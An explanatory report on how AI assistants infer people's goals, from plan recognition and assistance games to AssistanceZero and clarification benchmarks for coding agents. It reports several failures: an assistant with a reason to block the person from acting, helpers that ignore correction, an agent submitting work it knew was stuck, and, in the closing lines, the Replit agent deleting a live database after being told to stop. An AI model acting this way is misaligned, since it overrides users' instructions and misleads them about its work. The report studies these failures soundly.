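*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person knows what the house should look like, and the two cannot talk, so the assistant has to work out the plan by watching what the person does. This is the first of three cases about inferring intent, and the only one in which the evidence consists of actions alone.

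### Plan recognition

Researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s as plan recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal and its intended steps from its actions so far. Traditionally, the observer had a plan library, a hand-written list of goals broken down into steps. A person who boils water might be making tea or pasta. If they then open a jar of tomato sauce, only the pasta plan contains both actions.

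Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that such libraries are tedious to write and may not include the plan the agent is following. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the plan library with a planner, a program that finds the most efficient way to reach a goal. In a later version, the observer calculates for each possible goal how much less efficient the best plan would be if it had to include the actions seen so far. Walking past the post office might add ten minutes to a trip to the library but nothing to a trip to the station, so someone who walks past it is probably going to the station.

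Plan recognition is one of seven main methods of modelling another agent in Albrecht and Stone's survey.

| Method | What the observer works out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | How likely each action is | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Which of several known types the agent belongs to | Misleading if the agent fits none of them |
| Classification | A label, such as "aggressive" or "defensive" | Needs a lot of data, usually before the encounter |
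| Plan recognition | The goal and, roughly, the next steps | Plan library may be incomplete |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, given what the agent expects the observer to do | Slow, and assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | The agent's preferences and beliefs about causes | Copes badly with long series of decisions |
| Group modelling | The joint actions, goal or plan of a group | Very complex, because members depend on one another |

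(PLASTIC, the system for working with unfamiliar teammates, uses type-based reasoning.)

Most plan recognition methods assume the agent does not know anyone is watching. That is reasonable for catching an intruder in a computer network, but a person with a helper knows the helper is watching and may act in a way that makes the goal clearer.

### From actions to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in 2000, infers a person's reward function rather than their plan. The first methods assumed that the person behaved optimally. Many reward functions fit any optimal behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so these methods chose the one under which the observed behaviour earned more reward than the alternatives by the widest margin.

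People make mistakes, however, and later methods usually assume that they are "noisily rational", meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. In the notation of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the probability that a person with goal θ takes action a in state s is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β is a rationality parameter. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and as β grows, they choose the best action more and more reliably.

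Suppose someone in Minecraft is building either a tower (goal A) or a wall (goal B), and both are equally likely at first. Placing the next block on top of the last one is worth 1 for a tower and 0 for a wall, and placing it alongside is worth 0 for a tower and 1 for a wall. With β = 2,

P(top | tower) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and P(top | wall) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 0.12.

If the person places a block on top, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a tower from 50% to

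0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 88%.

A second step of the same kind raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 98%.

This confidence depends on the assumption that mistakes are random and independent, but real people often repeat their mistakes. Suppose the person wants a wall but has misread the controls and puts three blocks on top. The formula treats each block as new evidence, so the observer becomes more than 99% sure that the person wants a tower.

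### What behaviour cannot reveal

Now suppose that the person wants a wall but tends to choose the worse action, so that β is −2. They then put the block on top 88% of the time, exactly like a person who wants a tower and has a β of 2. An observer could not tell the two people apart, however long they watched.

This is a small instance of the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, introduced in the first section. Preferring the simpler explanation does not identify the goal either, because reversing both the goal and the sign of β gives an explanation that is about as simple.

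In their more realistic example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. Perhaps she wants to win his money and calls because the odds favour her. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and thinks his confidence means he has the better hand. Either of these opposite goals explains the call. People would soon guess which is right by watching Alice in other situations, but only because they already assume a lot about how she thinks.

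Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a helper assumes nothing, then whatever it does, some possible goal makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

One reply is to make assumptions about human error. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as overvaluing immediate rewards. Someone who buys a doughnut whenever they walk past the bakery may still prefer to eat salad, and a model that includes this bias can infer that preference. But people have hundreds of biases, and a model has to include the strength of each one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

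Another reply is that people can say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann treat speech as another form of behaviour, and note that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values. Words therefore help only if the listener assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption seems safe for most requests, and it lets an assistant learn the goal faster from "I'm building a wall" than from watching the person place blocks.

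Language also lets a system represent goals that nobody has listed in advance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes several guesses about what the user wants, in ordinary words, and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The system doesn't calculate how probable the user's exact words would be under each guess, because typos and the length of the text often distort such probabilities. It also decides whether a clarifying question is worth asking, which the next section covers.

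### The assistance game

A helper has to infer a person's reward and then use it to help that person. A robot that watches someone every morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game, now usually called an assistance game, that avoids this mistake. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both of their actions and the person's goal θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and has to learn more about θ during the game.

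Because both players want the robot to know θ, the person has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

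If the person ignores the robot, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that paperclips and staples are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it leaves out this kind of teaching.

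Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. This is much easier than the general problem for two agents with separate observations, but still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. Even so, the games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

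### How AssistanceZero works

The Minecraft game takes place in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. It has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The goals are houses that people built for an earlier research project, shrunk to fit where necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the test houses separate from the training houses. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

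Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, alongside a simulated person. An untrained assistant does not know the goal, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions and encouraging it to place correct blocks helped slightly. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it can give the assistant a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can earn the reward for the work itself.

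AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves and choosing the most promising. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to calculate where each move leads, but a building assistant cannot calculate what the person will do next or whether a block is correct, because both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict four things from the history of the game: good actions for the assistant, the total reward to expect, the person's next action, and the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house. The search uses these predictions in place of known rules.

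Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that an empty cell should hold stone. Placing stone there earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 points on average. If the chance is 40%, the same action loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant usually does better to wait until it has seen more of the person's actions. It can start with work that requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging the foundation once the person has outlined it.

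The table compares the assistants on houses they had not seen in training. Laidlaw and colleagues used two simulated people, one that only imitated recorded players and one that also planned ahead.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, first version | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
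| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained only | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

The pretrained assistant was trained in a way that mimics the early training of a language model. Its network learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the goal, and the assistant acted when it was confident of what the person would do next. The fine-tuned version also learned to copy an experienced human helper. Both were weak competitors because neither was a language model and the fine-tuned version had only nine recorded games of the human helper to learn from. The results show that AssistanceZero works better than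 simple imitation in this game, but they don't show how it would compare with a current language-model agent.

### Where the model of the person comes from

An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may misinterpret what real people do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people with recordings of five volunteers. The two that only maximised reward predicted the volunteers' actions badly and built much too fast. Those that only imitated the volunteers predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes they had finished at most 71% of the house, compared with 95% for real people. A simulated person that combined imitation with planning predicted actions almost as well and finished 91%. The researchers used it to train the final assistant.

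The researchers found a practical way around the limit on inferring goals from behaviour. They gave each volunteer a house to build, displayed as a transparent blueprint in the game. Because they knew the goal, they could learn how people turn a goal into actions, including the mistakes they make. They still had to assume that the volunteers wanted to build that house, and that people pursue their own goals in much the same way as assigned ones. The first assumption is hard to doubt, but the second could easily fail for goals that people have not thought through.

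### Sixteen people and four helpers

In the study with people, each of 16 participants built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them anything about their helper.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human assistant. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

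With 16 participants, the ratings are imprecise (the 90% confidence interval for AssistanceZero runs from 2.7 to 3.5), but the difference from the fine-tuned assistant is too large to be due to chance. The study's main weakness is that every goal was a small house from the same collection. CoinRun's agents also did well on new levels until researchers moved the coin, and nobody knows how this assistant would behave if a person wanted to build something else, such as a bridge.

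### Helpers that cannot be corrected

Some helpers that infer goals are harder to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a robot and a person who take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but it has to go at the side if they want the other shape.

Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that the person wants the L, but the person actually wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that uses standard inverse reinforcement learning reasons that people who want the L choose the side half the time, while people who want the other shape always do. The probability of the other shape rises to

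0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

The robot still assigns the L a higher probability and adds the block that completes it. It would have done the same if the person had put their block on top instead. The person cannot stop it, and assuming that people are more rational does not help.

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the person knows it is watching. Someone who wanted the L could have put the block on top, which would have ruled out the other shape. Putting it on the side therefore suggests the other shape, and people who expect the robot to reason this way can make their goal clear in one move. Critics object that people don't always try to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot still gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do. They tested it on simple block-building, and their proof covers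 only games in which one action can reveal the goal.

For assistance games in general, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. This limit applies to the worst case, so assistants might still do much better on ordinary tasks, where people's goals follow familiar patterns.

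An assistant could also try to help without inferring the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the text it can predict with confidence. It fills in routine code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. This avoids some wrong guesses about the goal, but such an assistant could not take over a whole task.

### Theory of mind in language models

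Theory of mind is the ability to infer other people's beliefs, desires and goals. In a well-known test from 1983, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. Children pass if they say that the boy will look in the first cupboard. A helper should make the same prediction and also tell the boy that his mother has moved the chocolate.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research on theory of mind in language models has tested them with questions about a story or video. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) asked a related kind of question, using classic plan-recognition problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The models received a list of possible goals, 14 on average, and some or all of an agent's actions. An answer counted as correct if the true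 goal was among those the model rated most likely.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The older method counts how many of a goal's required actions have already occurred.

| Share of actions seen | Older method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead in the first row is misleading because it named an average of about five goals per problem, while the older method named 1.3. When every action was visible, both named about one. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, so it seems to have relied on which goals sounded plausible. GPT-5.4 used the additional evidence but found the goal in only 54% of the hardest problems, where plans averaged 52 actions. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation,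 which may have hurt models that did little private reasoning first. Newer models may well do better.

Zhang and colleagues used the same simulated worlds to test separately whether a model can identify a person's goal and whether it can help them reach it. In one world, a person wants to bring together two coloured blocks. In the question-answering test, the model is given part of the person's path and has to identify the two blocks. In the assistance test, it has to update its guesses after every step and decide when to act. It can wait so long that the person has already done the work, or act too soon on a wrong guess and slow them down. It is scored on how much faster the person finishes with its help.

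They found that language models alone were not good enough. Combining a model with explicit calculations like those in the tower example improved accuracy, but this was slow and expensive. MindZero trains a small model to do the same reasoning in one step. The model proposes several hypotheses m₁, m₂, … about the person's goals and beliefs, with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, and receives the reward

Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

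The first sum is high if the hypotheses are plausible and would make the person's actions likely. The second part rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open. After this training, small models did significantly better than the alternatives on both the questions and the assistance tasks, and one effectively helped real people in real time.

The training data is easy to produce because nobody has to label what the person was thinking. But a planner or another language model has to supply P(actions | mᵢ), which depends on assumptions about how people pursue their goals. If those assumptions are wrong, the trained model will learn the same mistake.

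Correct inference also does not guarantee useful action, as Goel and colleagues found with their language-model cooks in Overcooked.

### What would count as a solution

Outside a laboratory, nobody can give the helper a list of possible goals. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that existing helpers of this kind receive the possible goals and a model of human behaviour in advance, and ignore habits, such as having coffee at eight every morning. *Act2Intention* (2026) offers more natural training and test data, with 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions from 52 phone apps.

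The next step would be to let people choose their own goals. Before the helper arrived, each participant would privately describe what they wanted, perhaps a garden in Minecraft, a rearranged kitchen or a holiday budget. They could revise the description if they changed their minds. The helper would see only their actions, and its developers would have no recordings of people doing that kind of task. Some participants should be beginners who keep making the same mistake.

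Every few minutes, the organisers would ask the helper for its guesses and a probability for each. About 80% of the guesses given a probability of 80% should match the private descriptions. The organisers would also record how much time the person saved, how often the person undid the helper's work, and how many actions the person needed to correct a wrong guess. Measuring the guesses separately from the help would show whether an unhelpful agent had guessed the person's goal wrong or had failed to act on a correct guess.

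The participants would do similar tasks with experienced human helpers they had never met. Human helpers are the right standard because Armstrong and Mindermann's limit applies to them too, so no helper can be right about everyone. The problem would be solved if participants finished as quickly with the agent as with the human helpers and undid its work no more often, even when they had a kind of goal the agent had never seen.

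## Incomplete requests: when agents ask and when they guess

The Minecraft assistant could only watch the person it was helping. Most language-model agents can also ask questions, so an agent with an underspecified request has to decide whether to ask or guess. Suppose the manager of a small company tells a coding agent to "add an export button to the customer page". This could mean several things:

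- The button could export every customer, or only those that match the filters on the screen.
- The file could be a spreadsheet, a PDF for printing, or a format that another program reads.
- It could include phone numbers and notes about complaints, or only names and addresses.
- All employees could have the button, or only managers.

The agent can settle some of this from the code. If other pages already export spreadsheets, this one probably should too. But the code is unlikely to show whether the manager wants all the customers or only the filtered ones.

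### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Eric Horvitz included a similar idea in his 1999 principles for software that shares control with a person. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking question a as

V(a | h) = E[ max E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max E(U(y) | h),

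where h is the conversation so far, o is the user's answer, and U(y) is how much the user values the result y. Each maximum is over the results the agent could produce. The first term is the best the agent can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best it can expect without asking.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the manager wants every customer and a 30% chance that they want only the filtered ones. The right version earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 20, and asking a question loses 1. Guessing the likelier version yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, while asking yields 10 − 1 = 9. If the chances are 98% and 2%, guessing yields 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, which is more than the 9 from asking, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

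Asking and guessing are equally good when the agent is about 96.7% sure. If a wrong guess carried a penalty of 200, perhaps because it would expose private notes, the agent would need to be 99.5% sure. If instead the manager were on a long flight and waiting for an answer carried a penalty of 10, an agent that was 70% sure would do better to guess.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that assigns 98% probability to an interpretation that is right 70% of the time will guess, and will average 1 instead of the 9 it would get by asking.

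### Coding agents given shortened reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents notice when a request is incomplete. They took 500 well-described problems from real software projects and had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions, removing details such as error messages and code. GPT-4o also played the user. It answered questions using only the full description, and said it did not have the information if the answer was not there.

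In one experiment, agents were given shortened problem descriptions and instructed to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full descriptions. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. Asking improved results by up to 74% over working from the shortened descriptions without asking.

In another experiment, agents received either a full or a shortened description at random and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt told them that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often, in percent, they asked nothing about a shortened description (a missed gap) and how often they asked about a full one (a needless question).

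| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 8 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 | 0 | 10 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 | 0 | 66 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 | 30 | 94 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about almost everything, whether or not anything was missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves ordinary programming problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. This should have been an easy test, because the shortened descriptions looked so different from the full ones. (The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored for longer before asking would have counted as silent.)

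The agents also differed in what they asked. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to ask, it averaged four questions per problem and learned nearly as much as Qwen did with six, because it read the code first and asked only for what it could not find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user would not know.

### Details that arrive later

A user may supply the missing details without being asked, but by then the agent may have committed to a guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. One example asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which leaves Jay with 12 an hour, so the right answer is five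 hours.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much wider. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers.

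Later work suggests that developers can correct much of this but have not always done so. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely closed the gap in five small open models. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) still finds a drop on questions that require looking up documents, and warns that a highly capable model can lose its entire advantage when details arrive over several turns.

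### Serving customers under a policy

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a widely used test in which an agent has to learn what a customer wants while obeying a company's rules. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction, hidden from the agent, that states the customer's identity, goal and preferences.

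The instruction and the policy together allow only one correct outcome. A program checks whether the final database matches that outcome and whether the agent gave the customer any information they requested. This makes grading easy, but an agent can pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

Sierra, which created the benchmark, has since released harder versions. In τ²-bench, released in June 2025, the customer can also act, as in technical support, where the agent may have to guide someone through a repair. In March 2026, τ³-bench added spoken conversations and a banking test in which the agent has to find the policy in a large collection of internal documents.

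At that time, leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the older tasks on the first try, but Sierra reports that the best model on the banking test, GPT-5.2, passed only 25.5%. Giving agents the relevant documents raised the best score to about 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. Sierra also reports that the best score on spoken versions of the older tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

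These scores measure clarification only indirectly. An agent can fail because it never asked about a preference, but also because it misread a rule or took the steps in the wrong order.

### Asking and guessing in 2026

Newer benchmarks specifically test whether and when agents ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models carried out office tasks with missing details and could question the user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

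*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 database and programming tasks, each with three to five crucial details removed or obscured. One task is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the missing details. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

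| Model | Database, all details given | Database, had to ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

Agents did not always ask about the gaps they noticed. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Agents also could not ask everything at the start, because many gaps became visible only during the work. When Opus could not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

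Trinh and colleagues chose to leave out details that an agent could not guess, and they counted a task as solved only if the agent filled every gap. With everyday requests, an agent can usually guess some of the missing details or succeed without them.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and four other recent models, each in four harnesses, on 48 tasks. The researchers made the goal, the background information or the restrictions ambiguous, or left them out. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any restriction, including those it had not seen. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

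| What was missing | Finished the task (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Background information | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Even with perfect answers, the agents would have made up less than half of the loss in each case, because they asked too rarely. In three of the harnesses, they asked in roughly a tenth of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%, so the harness affects how often a model asks. The zero in the last row is partly a product of the test, since an agent with no hint of a restriction has little reason to ask about one. (In the next case, the Replit incident, the user had stated the restriction.)

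The decision rule calls for more caution when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this on five widely used agent configurations, using vague instructions for managing computer systems. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because it was unclear which one the user meant, and signs of how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

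Models do better when their whole job is to ask. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave six models software requests of about ten words and had them interview a simulated user before writing a list of requirements. The true list averaged 193 items. Models scored 1 for each item they covered, 0 for each they left out and −1 for each they contradicted. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.84 per item with an expert user, 0.68 with a vague one and 0.66 with one who kept changing their mind. Claude Opus 5 came second, with 0.72, 0.50 and 0.51. Interviewing the user consistently improved the lists and also improved the software built from them.

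None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may ask more sensibly.

### Why training may reward guessing

Developers often train agents on tasks with complete instructions and automatic tests, where asking a question uses up a step and gains nothing. If a detail is missing, there is usually nobody to supply it. Suppose the agent scores 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and has a 30% chance of guessing the detail correctly. Guessing scores 0.3 on average, and stopping to ask scores 0. A wrong guess also scores 0, so the agent is penalized no more for the kind of mistake that lost the manager 20 than for asking.

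Training of this kind can therefore make a model ask less often but not more often, much as no CoinRun level gave the agent a reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks for scoring a lucky guess the same as a careful question. Such training is a plausible explanation for why Qwen 3 Coder didn't ask questions, though testing this directly would require training the same model with and without someone to answer it.

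Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 for each question about a real gap in the request and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, so what the model learned was not specific to one kind of task.

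*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a way to score a question without anyone labelling the gaps. The reward is

log P(correct answer | user's reply) − log P(correct answer | no reply),

as calculated by a separate, unchanging model. If a table lists a company's losses for 2018 and 2019 and the user asks for "the loss", asking which year they mean earns a high reward. Asking why they want to know probably earns almost nothing.

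M R and colleagues tested such training with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The share of details it recovered rose from 28% to 78% when it could ask one question per hidden detail. With no questions allowed, the trained model did no better than the original, so it had learned to ask, not just to guess better.

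In the study that followed, 76 people described a photograph, answered a model's questions for as long as they liked, and received a generated image. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. With the trained model, they also finished sooner, and the questions improved the image's resemblance to the photograph about twice as much. But each question was about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more text overall. They could also see the photograph throughout, whereas the manager may not have thought about filtered lists at all.

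This assistant asked a question every turn until the person stopped it, so the study shows that training can improve what a model asks, but not that it can improve the model's judgement of when to ask. In simulations where the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

### The cost of needless questions

People delegate work partly to avoid making every small decision themselves. If a manager asks an agent to add an export button, and the agent asks about the button's colour, its label and the name of the exported file, the manager still has to design the feature. The manager may also have no preference about some of these choices.

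Trinh and colleagues penalise excessive questions with a score called Ask-F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally, although the manager would much rather answer a question about private notes than one about file names.

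GPT-5.6 Sol got good results in Chen and colleagues' interviews, but its questioning could take up a lot of the user's time. With the expert user, it stopped after two or three rounds. With the vague user, it typically went on for 14 or 15, and only 8% of its questions clarified a requirement. These users were simulated, and a busy manager might not put up with so many questions.

### Simulated users

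Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models playing the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. An agent built on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

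The simulators were easier to work with than people. They were more polite, complained less, and tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. People wrote only a few words in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

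People also rated as successful 71% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful a third of those it had marked as successes. These participants were playing a role too, so real customers might differ from them.

In Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first but also played the simulated user, which may have made the user's answers unusually easy for it to interpret. Laban and colleagues think their simulation was too easy for every model, because the user always supplied all the details eventually. Real users sometimes don't, though they can also lose patience and restate the whole request, which would help the model.

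In the study with photographs, a model that had practised only with simulated users also asked real people better questions. This is encouraging, but it is one small study of one kind of task.

### What would count as a solution

A good test would use requests that people make in their own work, such as the manager's request about the export button, and let those people answer, ignore or misunderstand the agent's questions as they normally would. It would include complete requests, requests with gaps that the agent could fill by looking around, and requests with gaps that only the user could fill, and developers would not know which were which.

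The organisers would vary the stakes separately. The same gap would appear once in a draft that the user could easily change and once in a message about to go to every customer. Some users would be at their desks, and others could reply only the next day. An agent following the decision rule would ask more often before sending the message and less often when the user was away. Agents would also have to report a probability for each reading, so the organisers could check those probabilities against what the users wanted.

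For comparison, experienced human assistants who had never met these users would handle similar requests. Users would say what each result was worth to them and how much time they had spent answering questions and correcting mistakes. The problem would be solved if, after accounting for that time, users gained as much from the agent as from the human assistants, and if the agent made expensive wrong guesses no more often than the assistants did. Both conditions would have to hold for users who are vague or change their minds, since they need the most help.

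## The Replit database deletion: keeping within what the user allowed

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to stop making changes. Unlike an agent that hasn't been told how an export button should work, this one didn't have to guess what its user wanted or decide whether to ask, because Lemkin had already stated the relevant limit.

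### Nine days of work and a freeze

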